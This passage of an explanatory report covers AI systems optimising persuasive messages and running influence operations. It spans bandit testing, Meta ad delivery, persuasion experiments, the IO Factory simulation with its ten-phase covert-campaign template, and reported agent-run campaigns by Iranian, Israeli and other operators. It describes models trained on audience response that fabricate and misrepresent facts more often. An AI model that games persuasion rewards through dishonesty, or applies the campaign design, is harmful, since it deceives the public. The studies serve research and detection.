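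2. For the next recipient, draw a random response rate for each email from the range that its counts make plausible. (Formally, this is a beta distribution with the two counts as its parameters.)
3. Send the email with the highest draw.
4. Add one to the first count if the person donates, or to the second if not.
5. Repeat for the next recipient.

Suppose two emails have each gone to 100 people, and email A has brought in three donations and email B six. An ordinary test would be inconclusive. Under Thompson sampling, B's draw will be higher about 83% of the time, so roughly five of the next six people will get B. The rest will still get A, which gives it a chance to recover if B was just lucky.

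A bandit suits a December appeal, where the charity would rather raise money than learn precisely how much worse email A was. But the information it can get from 200 people is still limited. It also assumes that response rates stay the same. If B gets most of the traffic in the last week of December, when people give more anyway, its average will be too high.

A bandit algorithm chooses between existing messages, while a language model can write new ones. A field study of health messages, *Structured Exploration vs. Generative Flexibility* (2026), compared the two approaches and a hybrid. In one version, a bandit algorithm called Thompson sampling chose a behaviour-change technique, and the participant received a fixed message written by psychologists. In another, a language model chose the technique and adapted the message using that participant's earlier messages and ratings. In the hybrid,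 the bandit chose the technique and the language model wrote the message.

The bandit pooled everyone's ratings, while the model was given only about five or six messages from one person's history. That may be enough to show that somebody dislikes being compared with others, but it is very little evidence about which technique works. Both methods learned from helpfulness ratings on a scale of one to five, and people may rate a message as helpful without acting on it.

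Experiments like this, in which a model revises its messages from people's measured responses, are still rare.

### Testing on simulated readers

*Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (Persson, 2026) tested language models as stand-ins for human readers, using an archive of headline tests from the news site Upworthy. The simulated readers' raw responses recovered only 39% of the effect measured in people. Adjusting those responses to match human data closed the gap. A charity that tests its emails on simulated donors because it has too few supporters would therefore still need human data to make the same adjustment.

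Another approach is to ask a model which version of a web page will win. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) explains why such tools can look impressive. In published collections of A/B tests, the new version usually won, partly because people like to showcase their successes. A model that always prefers the changed page would therefore be right 75–85% of the time on these collections, but it wouldn't help anyone choose between versions. A fair test compares the model with a rule that always picks the new version.

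### Late and misplaced credit

Suppose a woman sees the charity's advert on Monday, gets its email on Thursday and donates on Saturday after searching for the charity by name. The agent has to decide which message to credit. If it replaced the advert on Wednesday and counts donations by day, it may credit the new advert, which she never saw.

Delays in donating also change which messages appear to work best. A bandit that records everyone who has not yet donated as a refusal will favour emails that prompt an immediate £5 gift. An email that persuades people to talk to their partner and set up a monthly donation will look like a failure for the first week. The agent could wait for a fixed period before counting each person, but it would learn more slowly.

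Some people who donate after seeing an advert would have donated anyway. A lift test estimates how many by withholding the advert from a random group. If 30 of 1,000 people who could see the advert donate, and so do 27 of 1,000 people in the withheld group, the advert has probably produced three donations rather than 30. An ordinary A/B test on Meta has no withheld group. It also counts only the results that Meta can link to an advert, while a lift test counts all results (Burtch, Moakler and colleagues, 2025, *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments*).

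### When the platform chooses who sees each advert

Meta's A/B tests randomly decide which of two adverts each person is eligible to see. Meta's delivery system then chooses which eligible people see each advert, based partly on who seems likely to respond to it. The two adverts may therefore reach different kinds of people. Researchers call this divergent delivery.

Braun and Schwartz (2024), in *Where A-B Testing Goes Wrong*, found that adverts with the same intended audience were shown to different mixes of people. In 2018, while helping the City of Detroit recruit staff, they tested 14 adverts on Facebook and Instagram, which reached 96,150 people in three weeks. All were aimed at adults aged 18 to 40 living near the city, but women made up 52.2% of those who saw adverts for domestic violence officers and 47.4% of those who saw adverts for patrol officers. The researchers could see this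 difference because Facebook reports results by gender, but they could not see the many other characteristics that its system uses.

Divergent delivery can make the worse advert win. Braun and Schwartz invent an example with two types of people, "Poets" and "Quants", and two adverts, one based on words and one on numbers.

| | Words advert | Numbers advert |
|---|---|---|
| Extra responses per 100 Poets | 12 | 8 |
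| Extra responses per 100 Quants | 31 | 29 |
| Share of viewers who are Quants | 42% | 74% |
| Extra responses per 100 viewers | 20 | 24 |

The Words advert works better on both groups. The Numbers advert gets the better overall result because the platform shows it mostly to Quants, who respond more to either advert. If both audiences were 57% Quants, the result would be 23 for Words and 20 for Numbers. The advertiser sees only the bottom row, so it cannot tell that Words works better. Withholding each advert from a random group does not help, because this measures each advert correctly for its own audience but leaves the two audiences different.

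Burtch and colleagues, most of them Meta employees, accept that this happens. They examined 181,890 A/B tests and found that the audiences differed meaningfully in 22% of their comparisons of users' characteristics. In 3,204 lift tests, which compare people who could see an advert with similar people who could not, the figure was 0.16%. They say the A/B tests work as intended, because an advertiser wants to know how each advert will perform once Meta's system delivers it.

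That defence works if the agent only has to decide which advert to keep running on Meta, because the combined effect of the wording and the delivery is all it needs to know. But if the agent concludes that numbers persuade donors, and rewrites the charity's emails and leaflets accordingly, it may be wrong. The preference for plain whiteboard adverts in Liapakis's trial has the same weakness, since Meta may have shown them to people who sign up easily.

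Advertisers can reduce the problem by giving both adverts identical settings and choosing by hand where they appear. Burtch and colleagues found no imbalance in tests that were set up strictly enough, but only three of the 181,890 tests qualified, and a search over two years produced another 17. Email avoids the problem because the charity itself randomly assigns who gets each version.

### Training a model on clicks

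The agents described so far leave the underlying model unchanged and store what they learn as notes or counts. A company with enough data can instead train the model on the results. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest published test of this. All the researchers were current or former Meta employees.

To build AdLlama, the researchers began with pairs of past adverts that had the same picture and targeting but different text. They trained a model on these pairs to predict which text got more clicks per view. They then had a small language model write adverts, scored them with this predictor, and adjusted the language model so that high-scoring text became more likely.

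For ten weeks in 2024, Meta gave each of 34,849 American advertisers either AdLlama or an earlier model trained to imitate good adverts. Advertisers with AdLlama got 6.7% more clicks per view, a rise from about 3.1% to 3.3%, though the true gain could be anywhere from under 1% to about 13%. They also created 18.5% more variations of their text, which suggests they preferred what AdLlama wrote.

The trial compared two AI models, so it does not show how much better AdLlama was than a human copywriter. Advertisers still wrote the original text and chose which suggestions to publish. The researchers trained the model on clicks because purchases were too rare. They acknowledge that clicks stand in for the real goal, as cost per lead did in Liapakis's trial, and they did not report whether the extra clicks led to more sales.

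AdLlama learned from one batch of old results. The researchers suggest training it on the performance of its own adverts, but they did not do so in this experiment. The experiment therefore shows that a model can learn from responses, but not whether further rounds of training would help.

### Five rounds on live traffic

An experiment at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, did include repeated rounds (Jiang, Xia and colleagues, 2026, *A/B Agent*). An agent adjusted how the app recommends products, which differs from writing messages but uses a similar loop. It proposed a strategy, tried it on 10% of real traffic, compared the results with earlier rounds and proposed another. Human experts could block a strategy that threatened the system, but did not change it or judge its benefits.

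Over five rounds in eight days, the gain in sales value rose from 1.1% to 2.6%, 2.9%, 3.3% and finally 4.8%. Human experts working on the same problem reached 2.7% after ten rounds in 14 days.

The steady rise is encouraging, but the margins of error are wide. The gain could be anywhere from −3.4% to 5.6% in the first round and from 2.4% to 7.3% in the last. The last round's gain over the app's usual recommendations is unlikely to be due to chance. The agent's lead over the experts is small enough that it could be, though the agent did finish sooner.

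The choice of metric mattered here too. The final strategy did best on sales value but increased the number of orders by only 1.1%, compared with 2.3% for the experts' strategy. Clicks peaked in the second round, so the agent might have stopped there if Kuaishou had told it to maximise clicks.

### Changing what people say they think

Political persuasion experiments usually measure attitudes. In the largest, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 language models. They rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

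To test whether models could also learn from these responses, the researchers trained a second model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far each possible reply would change the participant's mind. The persuading model then wrote at least 12 replies at every turn and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This increased the effect of openly available models by 2.3 points. A small model that had shifted opinions by about 6 points shifted them by about 9 with this method, as much as a far larger commercial model. The gain for commercial models averaged only 0.6 points.

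Training a model to copy the most successful conversations had no clear effect on persuasion. Giving the models personal information about each participant increased persuasion by less than half a point. The most effective instruction was to provide plenty of facts and evidence, which worked better than storytelling or moral appeals.

But the changes that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Choosing replies by predicted persuasion reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. Instructing the models to use facts reduced accuracy more. Under that instruction, 62% of the claims made by one version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under the other instructions. With the combination of settings that the researchers estimated would be most persuasive, about 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with an average of 16%.

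False claims do not seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it became less accurate but no more convincing. More likely, models persuade by making many claims, and get more of them wrong when they have to produce so many. If so, a campaign could check its claims without losing much of its effect, although the experiment did not test this directly.

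A month later, 36–42% of GPT-4o's original effect remained. This is unusually good evidence of a lasting change, but only in what people said. Conversations were 41–52% more persuasive than a 200-word message, and the researchers doubt that many people would hold long political discussions with an AI outside a paid study. Emails sent by an agent would probably have smaller effects.

Current systems are very persuasive within a conversation. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), AI was more persuasive than ordinary people, the winners of a persuasion tournament and elite debaters, including four world champions.

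### Changing what people do

A campaign that changes attitudes may not change behaviour. In two experiments with 14,779 people, *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) measured whether participants signed real petitions or gave money to charity after talking to an AI. The conversations had sizeable effects on both actions. But the effects on attitudes and on actions were not correlated, and there was no evidence that supplying information, which changed attitudes, also changed behaviour. All eight strategies designed to prompt action prompted more of it than the best strategy for changing attitudes did.

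The net charity could therefore go wrong if its agent optimises messages for survey answers. After many rounds, the agent might become very good at convincing people that malaria nets are worthwhile without persuading them to buy any. Even a real donation on the day is only partial evidence about monthly giving, which depends on whether people are still happy with their decision when the next payment goes out.

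Emotional reactions can mislead in the same way. *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026) tested AI-written letters about climate change on parents in the United States. The letters, presented as if sent from the future, stirred emotions but did not increase engagement with climate action. An agent that judged the letters by readers' emotional reactions would have kept writing them.

### What happens to honesty

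If an agent judges its messages only by the response they get, a false claim that gets a better response will count as an improvement. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) studied this by training two small language models to win sales, votes and social media engagement. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two messages, and 20 simulated people chose between them. The researchers then trained the model on the winning messages. The results below come from a second method, in which the model also learned to predict the audience's comments.

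GPT-4o mini simulated all the customers, voters and social media users in training, and a related model, GPT-4o, checked the messages for problems. The table gives the share of messages with each problem before and after training.

| Problem | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Disinformation in elections | 5.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
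| Populist rhetoric in elections | 26.7% | 29.9% | 23.0% | 25.0% |
| Disinformation on social media | 1.7% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Encouraging harmful behaviour on social media | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.4% |

Nine of the ten rates rose, although the models were instructed to remain truthful. One trained model described a watch case as silicone with no basis in the product description. Another changed the reported death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80.

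The paper's most striking figure, a 188.6% increase in disinformation, is a rise from 1.7% to 4.8%. The link between winning and dishonesty is also weaker than the title suggests. Llama's disinformation on social media fell even though its posts became more popular. Qwen's misrepresentation in sales rose by 40%, but it barely improved at selling, winning about 50.5% of contests against its untrained version.

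El and Zou ran one test with real people, using Llama's sales pitches. Participants said the trained model's version would make them more likely to buy in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56%. This is evidence that some of what the model learned from simulated customers carried over to real people, but the participants only stated a preference and bought nothing. The study has no comparable evidence for votes or social media.

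Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, found a much larger effect with more intensive training. Their models acted as prosecutors in historical trials from London's Old Bailey and tried to persuade a juror, played by another model, to convict. The reward was the change in the juror's belief. With a sceptical juror, invented claims rose from about one per case to more than six.

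Fabrication was associated with greater persuasion in these trials, but not in Hackenburg and colleagues' conversations with people. The simulated juror may have been easier to fool. If so, an agent that practises on simulated audiences could learn to lie more than is effective with real ones.

The researchers then deducted points for dishonest and coercive tactics. This cut their use by more than half, but the smaller model's persuasiveness rose by only 27% during training, compared with about 75% when the reward did not depend on tactics. Starting from honest examples written by a stronger model gave a better compromise. Coercion was easier to remove than distortion of the facts.

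Wei and colleagues also taught the models to recognise fabricated evidence. The models learned to do this almost perfectly but still used about as many dishonest and coercive tactics as before. Similarly, if the director asks, the charity's agent might correctly say that £2 does not buy a net, and still write in the next email that it does.

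## What have simulated influence campaigns shown?

In simulations, groups of agents have carried out every stage of a covert political campaign after people chose its aim. These simulations provide much less evidence about whether such campaigns would persuade real people, because language models also play the audience. Researchers use simulations to study influence operations, which are organised efforts to change what an audience believes or does, often from a concealed source. A simulation lets them repeat an operation with one thing changed, which is impossible on a real platform.

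### How IO Factory works

The most complete of these simulations is IO Factory, which Olejnik and colleagues released in August 2026. It simulates a social media platform with accounts, followers, posts, likes and feeds. Language models play three kinds of participant. Civilians are the ordinary users, each with an invented personality and a score from 0 to 10 for every belief under study. Operators have ordinary public accounts but receive private instructions. The manager has no account, but reads summaries of the campaign's progress and sends guidance to the operators.

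That guidance reaches the public only through the operators. At each step, the software shows a selected operator some recent posts and the manager's latest guidance. The model picks one action, such as posting or commenting, from a permitted list, and a separate call to the model writes any text. The software checks that the operator may take that action at that point in the campaign, then publishes the result. A post can affect a civilian only if it appears in a feed or search and the civilian encounters it. The system records this encounter as an exposure.

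The campaign passes through ten phases:

1. Reconnaissance: studying the population
2. Narrative design: drafting messages
3. Infrastructure: establishing accounts
4. Content production: publishing the first posts
5. Laundering: relaying material through other accounts
6. Integration: joining wider conversations
7. Amplification: spreading the material further
8. Absorption: waiting while it circulates
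9. Adaptation: reviewing progress and revising the guidance
10. Evaluation: recording the final results

During adaptation, the manager can send the campaign back to an earlier phase.

Olejnik explains in *How we built and ran the first fully autonomous information operation* that the researchers chose the belief to target, the direction of change and the operating boundaries before each run. They also wrote the sequence of phases, the actions allowed in each phase and the conditions for moving on. The agents ran the campaign loop end to end, but they followed a template that people had designed, so they did not have to work out for themselves that a campaign should start by studying its audience.

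### From a post to a change in belief

A language model acts as judge of each exposure that enters the measurements. It rates how relevant the post is to the belief, which side it takes and how persuasive it is, and gives its confidence in that reading. A fixed rule then calculates how far the civilian's score moves:

Δ = p × τ × u × r × λ × d × γ

- Δ is the change in this civilian's score.
- p is how persuasive the judge considers the post.
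- τ is the civilian's trust in the source.
- u is a weight for this civilian, which makes some people easier to move than others.
- r is the repetition weight, which falls when the civilian sees the same post again.
- λ is the update rate that the researchers set for this belief.
- d is the direction in which the post pushes the belief, positive for up and negative for down.
- γ is the judge's confidence.

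The software adds Δ to the old score and keeps the total between 0 and 10. The repetition weight is ρⁿ, where ρ is a decay factor and n is the number of times the civilian has already seen the post. The weight cannot fall below a minimum that the researchers choose.

Suppose a civilian's support for eating insects has a score of 5, and the civilian sees a favourable post for the first time. With the invented values p = 0.6, τ = 0.5, u = 1, r = 1, λ = 0.2, d = 1 and γ = 0.8, the score rises by 0.048, to 5.048. If ρ is 0.5, seeing the same post again adds half as much, 0.024.

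Civilians also influence each other, so their scores can move without any campaign. To allow for this, the researchers paired each campaign run with a baseline run, which had the same civilians and rules but no operators or manager. They then calculated the directional lift:

L = q × [(A₁ − A₀) − (B₁ − B₀)]

A₀ and A₁ are the civilians' average scores at the start and end of the campaign run, and B₀ and B₁ are the same averages in the baseline run. The sign q is +1 if the campaign's goal is to raise the score and −1 if the goal is to lower it, so a positive lift means movement in the intended direction. If trust in public institutions fell from 5.0 to 4.6 in the campaign run and from 5.0 to 4.9 in the baseline run, the lift for a campaign meant to lower trust would be −1 × (−0.4 + 0.1), or 0.3.

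### What the lifts measure

Olejnik and colleagues ran 13 matched pairs of simulations for each of two campaign designs. Every run had 10,000 civilians, and the campaign runs also had 1,000 operators. One campaign was meant to raise two beliefs at once, and the other was meant to lower one.

| Aim | Lift on the 0–10 scale | Share of exposures that changed a score |
|---|---|---|
| Raise support for eating insects | 0.132 | 29.3% |
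| Raise trust in Russia | 0.130 | 33.5% |
| Lower trust in public institutions | 0.336 | 90.4% |

All three lifts are statistically significant but small, about 1% to 3% of the scale, even though one account in eleven belonged to the campaign and the system processed roughly 50 to 60 exposures per civilian. The campaign against public institutions had the largest effect, but it had a different subject and direction and only one target, so the results can't show which of these differences made its effect larger.

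These numbers do not estimate how far a real campaign would shift people's beliefs, as Olejnik and colleagues state. A model rates how persuasive each post is, and a rule the researchers chose converts that rating into a change of belief. Doubling λ would have made each exposure shift a civilian's belief twice as far, and the lifts would have roughly doubled without any post becoming more convincing.

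The lifts also don't show how much autonomy contributed, because the baseline had no operators at all. The comparison measures the effect of adding 1,000 coordinated accounts, and the same number of accounts following a fixed script might have done as well. Testing the manager's planning would require a third set of runs, with the operators but without the manager.

The rule that simulated agents use to update their opinions can change which strategy looks best. In *Competing Influence in LLM Populations*, Nasim and Fay (2026) had two campaigns with equal budgets compete for the opinions of 30 agents, which read each other's posts and rewrote their own views in words. Neither campaign had a spending schedule that was best regardless of what the other did. The researchers then replayed the same deliveries to simpler agents, each of which held its opinion as a single number and updated it by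 a formula. With these agents, both campaigns did best by spending late.

### Asking the simulated audience

In *Execution and assessment of agentic influence operations in simulated social networks*, Buitrago López, Montoro Aguilera and colleagues (2026) at the University of Murcia measured belief by asking a model to answer as each simulated user would, instead of using a fixed update rule. The model answered five questions about the same statement before the user had read any of the campaign's posts, and again at four points during the run. At those four points, it also received the posts the user had read so far.

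The researchers compared the first and last sets of answers using Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ and is zero when they are identical. Because it does not show the direction of a change, they also tracked average agreement with the statement. They measured reach as the share of ordinary users who read at least one of the campaign's messages.

One study tested three workflows in a simulated network of 1,000 agents, with the campaign controlling 4% to 45% of accounts. It ran each set-up five times and included a baseline with no campaign accounts.

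| Workflow | What the campaign accounts did | Reach | Effect on agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrative release | Spread a prepared message about immigration | Above 80% only with about 30% of accounts | Rose when the campaign had many accounts |
| Narrative support | Boosted the most common view in a discussion of China, Europe and the United States | Usually above 80%, even with 4% of accounts | Rose slightly more than it did without a campaign |
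| Counter-narrative reaction | Replied to the most common view in a discussion of the Russia–Ukraine war | Above 90% in four of five runs with 4% of accounts | Fell, although it rose without a campaign |

Reach is a poor proxy for persuasion. In the narrative support campaign, nearly everyone saw the messages, but agreement was already rising without them. The third workflow, which concerned the war, changed the most minds, but each workflow had a different topic, and views on the war may have been easier to change in this simulation.

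Agents made few of the strategic decisions. A person chose the topic, audience, objective and workflow, and fixed rules controlled what the accounts did. The language model wrote the posts and, in two of the workflows, identified the view to support or oppose. Buitrago López and colleagues therefore call their system "AI-enabled or hybrid" rather than fully autonomous. IO Factory's operators had more freedom because a model chose each of their actions, but people set the aim in both systems.

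### How closely do simulated audiences resemble people?

Both methods rely on a model's ability to predict what people find convincing. Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) tested this ability in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*. They asked 391 people in the UK for their views on universal basic income, penalty shootouts and weight-loss drugs. Each person read three Reddit comments on a topic, gave their view again and ranked the comments by how convincing they were. They then had six models predict each person's answers from the same comments, the person's starting view, and details such as age and personality.

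Five of the six models showed no consistent lean in their predictions of people's final views, which is a point in favour of simulation. But the models changed their views more often than people did, and by smaller amounts. Their rankings of the comments had almost no relation to people's rankings, with average correlations between −0.04 and 0.02, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. The value of p in IO Factory depends on a very similar judgement.

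When the six models had to guess people's starting views from their personal details, their predictions became much worse, and none reproduced the final views. Pohl and colleagues warn of "simulation drift", in which small errors in one round make the next round's starting point less realistic. Such errors could build up in a campaign simulation, which may have dozens of rounds.

Models also struggled to predict which arguments had changed someone's mind in real discussions. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) used 3,016 pairs of replies from a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and publicly mark any reply that changes it. In each pair, one reply had changed the poster's mind and the other had not. Eight models played the original poster and judged each reply separately. They were wrong 41–46% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

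Some of this error is probably unavoidable, because two people can react differently to the same argument. But some of it was systematic, with the models preferring replies that stayed close to the original post while people responded better to replies that brought in new material. The models also agreed with each other considerably more than with people, so a second model would be a poor independent check on IO Factory's judge. Comparing the judge's ratings with human ones, as Olejnik and colleagues propose, would be a better test.

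Many simulations have had weaker checks than this. *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (2025), a critical review, found that in the worst cases researchers only asked a model whether its own behaviour was believable.

### Agents that know their teammates

Coordination is easier to study in a simulation because researchers can observe what the operators do without knowing what anyone believes. In *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, Orlando, Ye and colleagues (2025) placed 10 operators among 40 ordinary users. Half of the ordinary users shared the campaign's politics and half opposed them. The operators had to promote a political candidate and spread a hashtag that only they knew at the start.

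The researchers compared three conditions. In the first, they gave each operator the goal but not its teammates' names. In the second, they gave it both. In the third, the operators held a strategy meeting every five steps, where they reviewed their results and each proposed three ideas. Another agent combined these into a ranked list of five for all the operators to follow. The researchers ran each condition three times.

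| Measure | Goal only | Teammates' names | Strategy meetings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of operators' re-shares that went to other operators' posts | 82% | 96% | 94% |
| Share of possible links between operators that formed | 74% | 89% | 89% |
| Overlap in what operators re-shared (0 to 1) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| Re-shares by ordinary users per operator post | 0.75 | 1.02 | 1.19 |
| Comments by ordinary users per operator post | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.33 |

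Knowing their teammates' names made the operators support each other almost as much as holding meetings did. One operator's stated reason for re-sharing a post was that several teammates had already engaged with it. Meetings did increase the overlap in what the operators re-shared, and ordinary users passed on more of the operators' posts. The operators' audience was no more varied in either condition than when they knew only the goal.

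In the meetings, the operators saw their results and changed their strategy, which is the closest this experiment came to a planning loop. The gains were modest, which suggests that the loop added little here. However, the ten agents already interacted with almost all their teammates, so they had little room to coordinate more.

The term "emergent" also needs some qualification. According to the paper's main text, the operators had no explicit coordination guidelines, but according to its appendix, the prompt that named their teammates also included explicit instructions to coordinate. Those instructions may explain part of the improvement. The appendix also describes a random draw that governed the choice of actions while the model generated the content, so it is unclear how many of the re-shares were tactical decisions by the model.

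Three runs per condition is very few. For the conference version, Orlando and colleagues (2026) increased this to ten and added a simulation with 500 agents, 100 of them operators. Ballon (2026) reports in *USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns* that the larger simulation gave consistent results. Neither version measured persuasion. An ordinary user that re-shares a hashtag helps spread it but may not support the candidate.

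### Advocates that argue the other side

All these experiments assign operators a side, but an agent might not argue for the side it is given. Nasim and Fay checked this in their simulation, where Claude Sonnet 5 wrote the messages for both campaigns, one assigned to argue that a claim was true and the other that it was false. A separate model read every message without being told which campaign had sent it and recorded which side the message took.

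In the campaign assigned to support the false claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism, 97% of the messages argued against it. In the campaign supporting the claim that 5G networks harm health, only 7% of the messages asserted the claim, and 55% hedged. Similarly, in the campaign assigned to oppose the well-supported claim that vaccination has greatly reduced child deaths, 58% of the messages argued for it.

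The two MMR campaigns were labelled as opponents, but both argued against the same false claim. Even with no campaign, the population became more sceptical of that claim, and this accounted for about two fifths of the total change when both campaigns were active. IO Factory is better protected against misreading a campaign's direction, because its judge records which way each measured post pushes opinion. Its matched baselines also make it easier to separate a campaign's effect from change that would have happened anyway.

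An agent can complete every step of a campaign without pursuing its assigned aim, so completing the steps does not show that it is reliably autonomous. In the MMR case, the agent typically opened by saying that it would not argue for the claim, which a person would have noticed by reading a single message. Someone who saw only how many messages were sent and how far opinion moved might have concluded that the campaign was running normally but failing to persuade.

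Refusals like this could hinder someone trying to spread a falsehood, but they were unreliable. The same model mostly argued its assigned side on the claim that approved genetically modified foods pose distinctive health risks, which Nasim and Fay classify as mostly false. It also mostly did so on all three contested claims, where a campaign can mislead people without saying anything plainly false. Other models may refuse less. IO Factory ran on Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight model that anyone can download, and its operators moved all three beliefs in the direction the researchers chose.

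## How much of a real influence operation do agents run?

In the operations that investigators have described in detail, people set the aim and designed the campaign, while AI wrote much of the material and software often published it. US officials say that agents handled every stage of some campaigns in 2026, but the evidence is not public. Investigators have published very little about who measured the results and changed the plan. A supposed agent that does neither may be little more than an automatic publishing system.

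### One Iranian network, two descriptions

On 18 September 2026, The New York Times reported that groups in Iran, China and Israel had used agents in covert social media campaigns. US officials told the Times that this was one of the first times agents built on Chinese models had handled every stage of an influence campaign, according to The Jerusalem Post's *NYT: State-backed, private groups used AI agents to manipulate online discourse*. The operators had deployed hundreds of agents on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok.

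Other summaries of the same article make a weaker claim. News's *Iran, China used AI agents in novel influence campaigns* (2026) reports that the agents did "nearly the entire process" and calls the campaigns relatively crude. The Times of Israel's *Israeli firms among those experimenting with AI-powered social media bots* describes them as posting without significant human direction. The examples in all three summaries are of opening accounts, writing posts, replying to people and coordinating messages. People may still have chosen the audience and read the results.

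A month earlier, Meta had been more cautious. In its *Adversarial Threat Report* (2026), which mainly covers the first half of the year, Meta said it had not yet seen hostile groups use agents "extensively at scale", though it had seen plenty of other automation. The report covers networks that Meta removed for coordinated inauthentic behaviour, its term for accounts that work together to mislead people using false identities. All of them used generative AI in some form, from profile photos to automatic production of text, images and video.

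Meta writes that some of these systems can work with "minimal human intervention per unit of output". The Jerusalem Post leaves out "per unit of output", which makes the phrase sound like a claim about whole campaigns. Meta's full phrase could also describe a campaign that a person spent a week planning before software wrote 10,000 comments, because that is very little human work per comment.

Meta and The New York Times seem to describe the same Iranian network. Meta removed four Facebook accounts and 31 Instagram accounts that posed as American activists, students and graphic designers and had about 79,400 followers. The campaign in The New York Times had nearly 80,000 followers. Its accounts also posed as Americans in large cities, posted memes and attacks on the Republican Party, and tagged journalists and politicians. The Times of Israel reports that Axios had already covered this campaign,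 and a Greek summary of the Axios story shows that it was about the network Meta removed (Proto Thema's *Η Meta «ξήλωσε» ιρανικό δίκτυο προπαγάνδας που χρησιμοποιούσε AI*).

Yet the officials and Meta differ on what the AI did. The officials describe agents that opened accounts and ran them. Meta writes that "operators" ran the accounts and that some of the content was AI-generated. Its report does not single out this network in the section on AI-enabled influence operations, where a network run by agents would have been an obvious example.

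Both accounts could still be true. Meta's statement is about how widely hostile groups use agents, so a single network of 35 accounts would hardly contradict it, even if agents ran the whole network. Intelligence agencies may also have seen software that Meta could not. But two or three people could run 35 accounts by hand, so its size is no reason to think that agents were involved.

The best evidence would be the agents' own logs, which would show what people told the agents to do and when. The operators reportedly used models that anyone can download, so no AI company is likely to have a copy of the logs. Meta's records might show whether software opened the accounts and how fast the accounts replied to people. If the accounts responded to fresh news while the operators were offline, that would suggest agents were running them, whereas regular posting could come from a simple scheduler.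 To show that agents also ran the plan loop, investigators would need an example of agents changing the audience or subject in response to a poor result, without a person ordering the change.

Even less is public about the Chinese campaign. An article in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, *الاستخبارات الأمريكية تفكك شبكة «وكلاء ذكاء اصطناعي» إيرانية على وسائل التواصل*, reports only that, according to US officials, China had tested the same methods.

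Two other operations that probably came from China used AI in a more familiar way. In one, people had ChatGPT write posts that claimed to be from Americans, as part of a campaign against new data centres (OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026)). OpenAI's *"Tech and Tariffs" Campaign* (2026) describes the other, in which people used ChatGPT to produce comments and cartoons about US trade policy, edit their work reports and help design systems for monitoring social media. The work reports suggest an office where staff reported to managers.

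### IntelEye's experiment

The clearest claim that a model made its own decisions comes from IntelEye, a Tel Aviv company founded in 2023 by former employees of the spyware maker NSO Group. Its co-founder Maor Sellek says the company bought 10,000 social media accounts and handed them to agents built on DeepSeek, a Chinese model. Only about 1,000 accounts worked. Ahead of Israel's October election, the agents commented on posts and tried to start conversations, some in support of Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu and some against him. Sellek says the agents were not very successful.

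According to the Israeli news site Ynet, Sellek said the model chose the topics and wrote the texts without direct human involvement. If so, it did some of the planning as well as the writing. But people chose the purpose of the exercise and bought the accounts, so even on the company's own description the agents did not handle every stage.

IntelEye denies that it runs influence campaigns. Sellek calls the work defensive research into how people could misuse models with weak safeguards, and how to detect that misuse. The mix of posts for and against Netanyahu fits that explanation, but would also fit an attempt to stir up arguments. Either way, the agents were talking to real people during an election campaign. Sellek concedes that the company should have told the platforms about the experiment.

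Meta's spokesperson described it as an apparent coordinated attempt to create inauthentic accounts on several platforms, and said Meta's automatic systems had removed most of the accounts. Those removals may partly explain why so few of the 10,000 accounts worked.

Meta's August report also describes an unnamed commercial operation in Israel. Ynet mentions it in connection with IntelEye, but The Times of Israel writes that The New York Times linked it to a second Israeli campaign without naming its operator. The targets also differ, since IntelEye's agents posted about Israeli politics, while Meta's list of the other network's targets includes France, Britain, Australia and several African countries, but not Israel.

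Meta removed 1,259 Facebook and Instagram accounts in that second case and thinks the network worked for several clients. Some of them used an AI company's service to write comments tailored to each post, which made the network's main accounts look popular. This automation was extensive, but Meta does not report that the software chose the clients' targets or revised their campaigns.

### Four operations that used Claude

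Developers, unlike platforms, have records of what people asked a model to do. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes nine influence operations whose operators used Claude. Four of them divided the work between people and software in very different ways.

The operation that needed the least human attention was also the least flexible. One person in Gaibandha District in Bangladesh ran fake news in Bengali that favoured the Awami League, which lost power in the 2024 uprising. A program prompted Claude for the same kind of batch each time: 15 headlines, three invented stories and 15 descriptions for an image generator. Other software turned the results into videos and queued them for YouTube at least a month ahead. Anthropic found at least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories, or about 100 batches.

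Anthropic calls this operation semi-autonomous. The person had already chosen the party, its enemies, the rural audience and the aggressive tone. Anthropic doesn't mention any step where views or comments affected the next batch. The queue was so long that the supposed news could not respond to the previous day's events. The system was much more like the charity's scheduled December appeal, with a model writing the text, than like an agent running a campaign.

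A network aligned with the National Council of Resistance of Iran (NCRI) gave its agent more freedom. The council is the political front of the People's Mojahedin Organization, an exiled opposition group. At least four of the people involved worked for the council's official media outlets. They shared an agent built on Claude, whose memory files contained the group's doctrine, approved sources and lists of banned words. These files let the agent keep producing material without a person directing each session.

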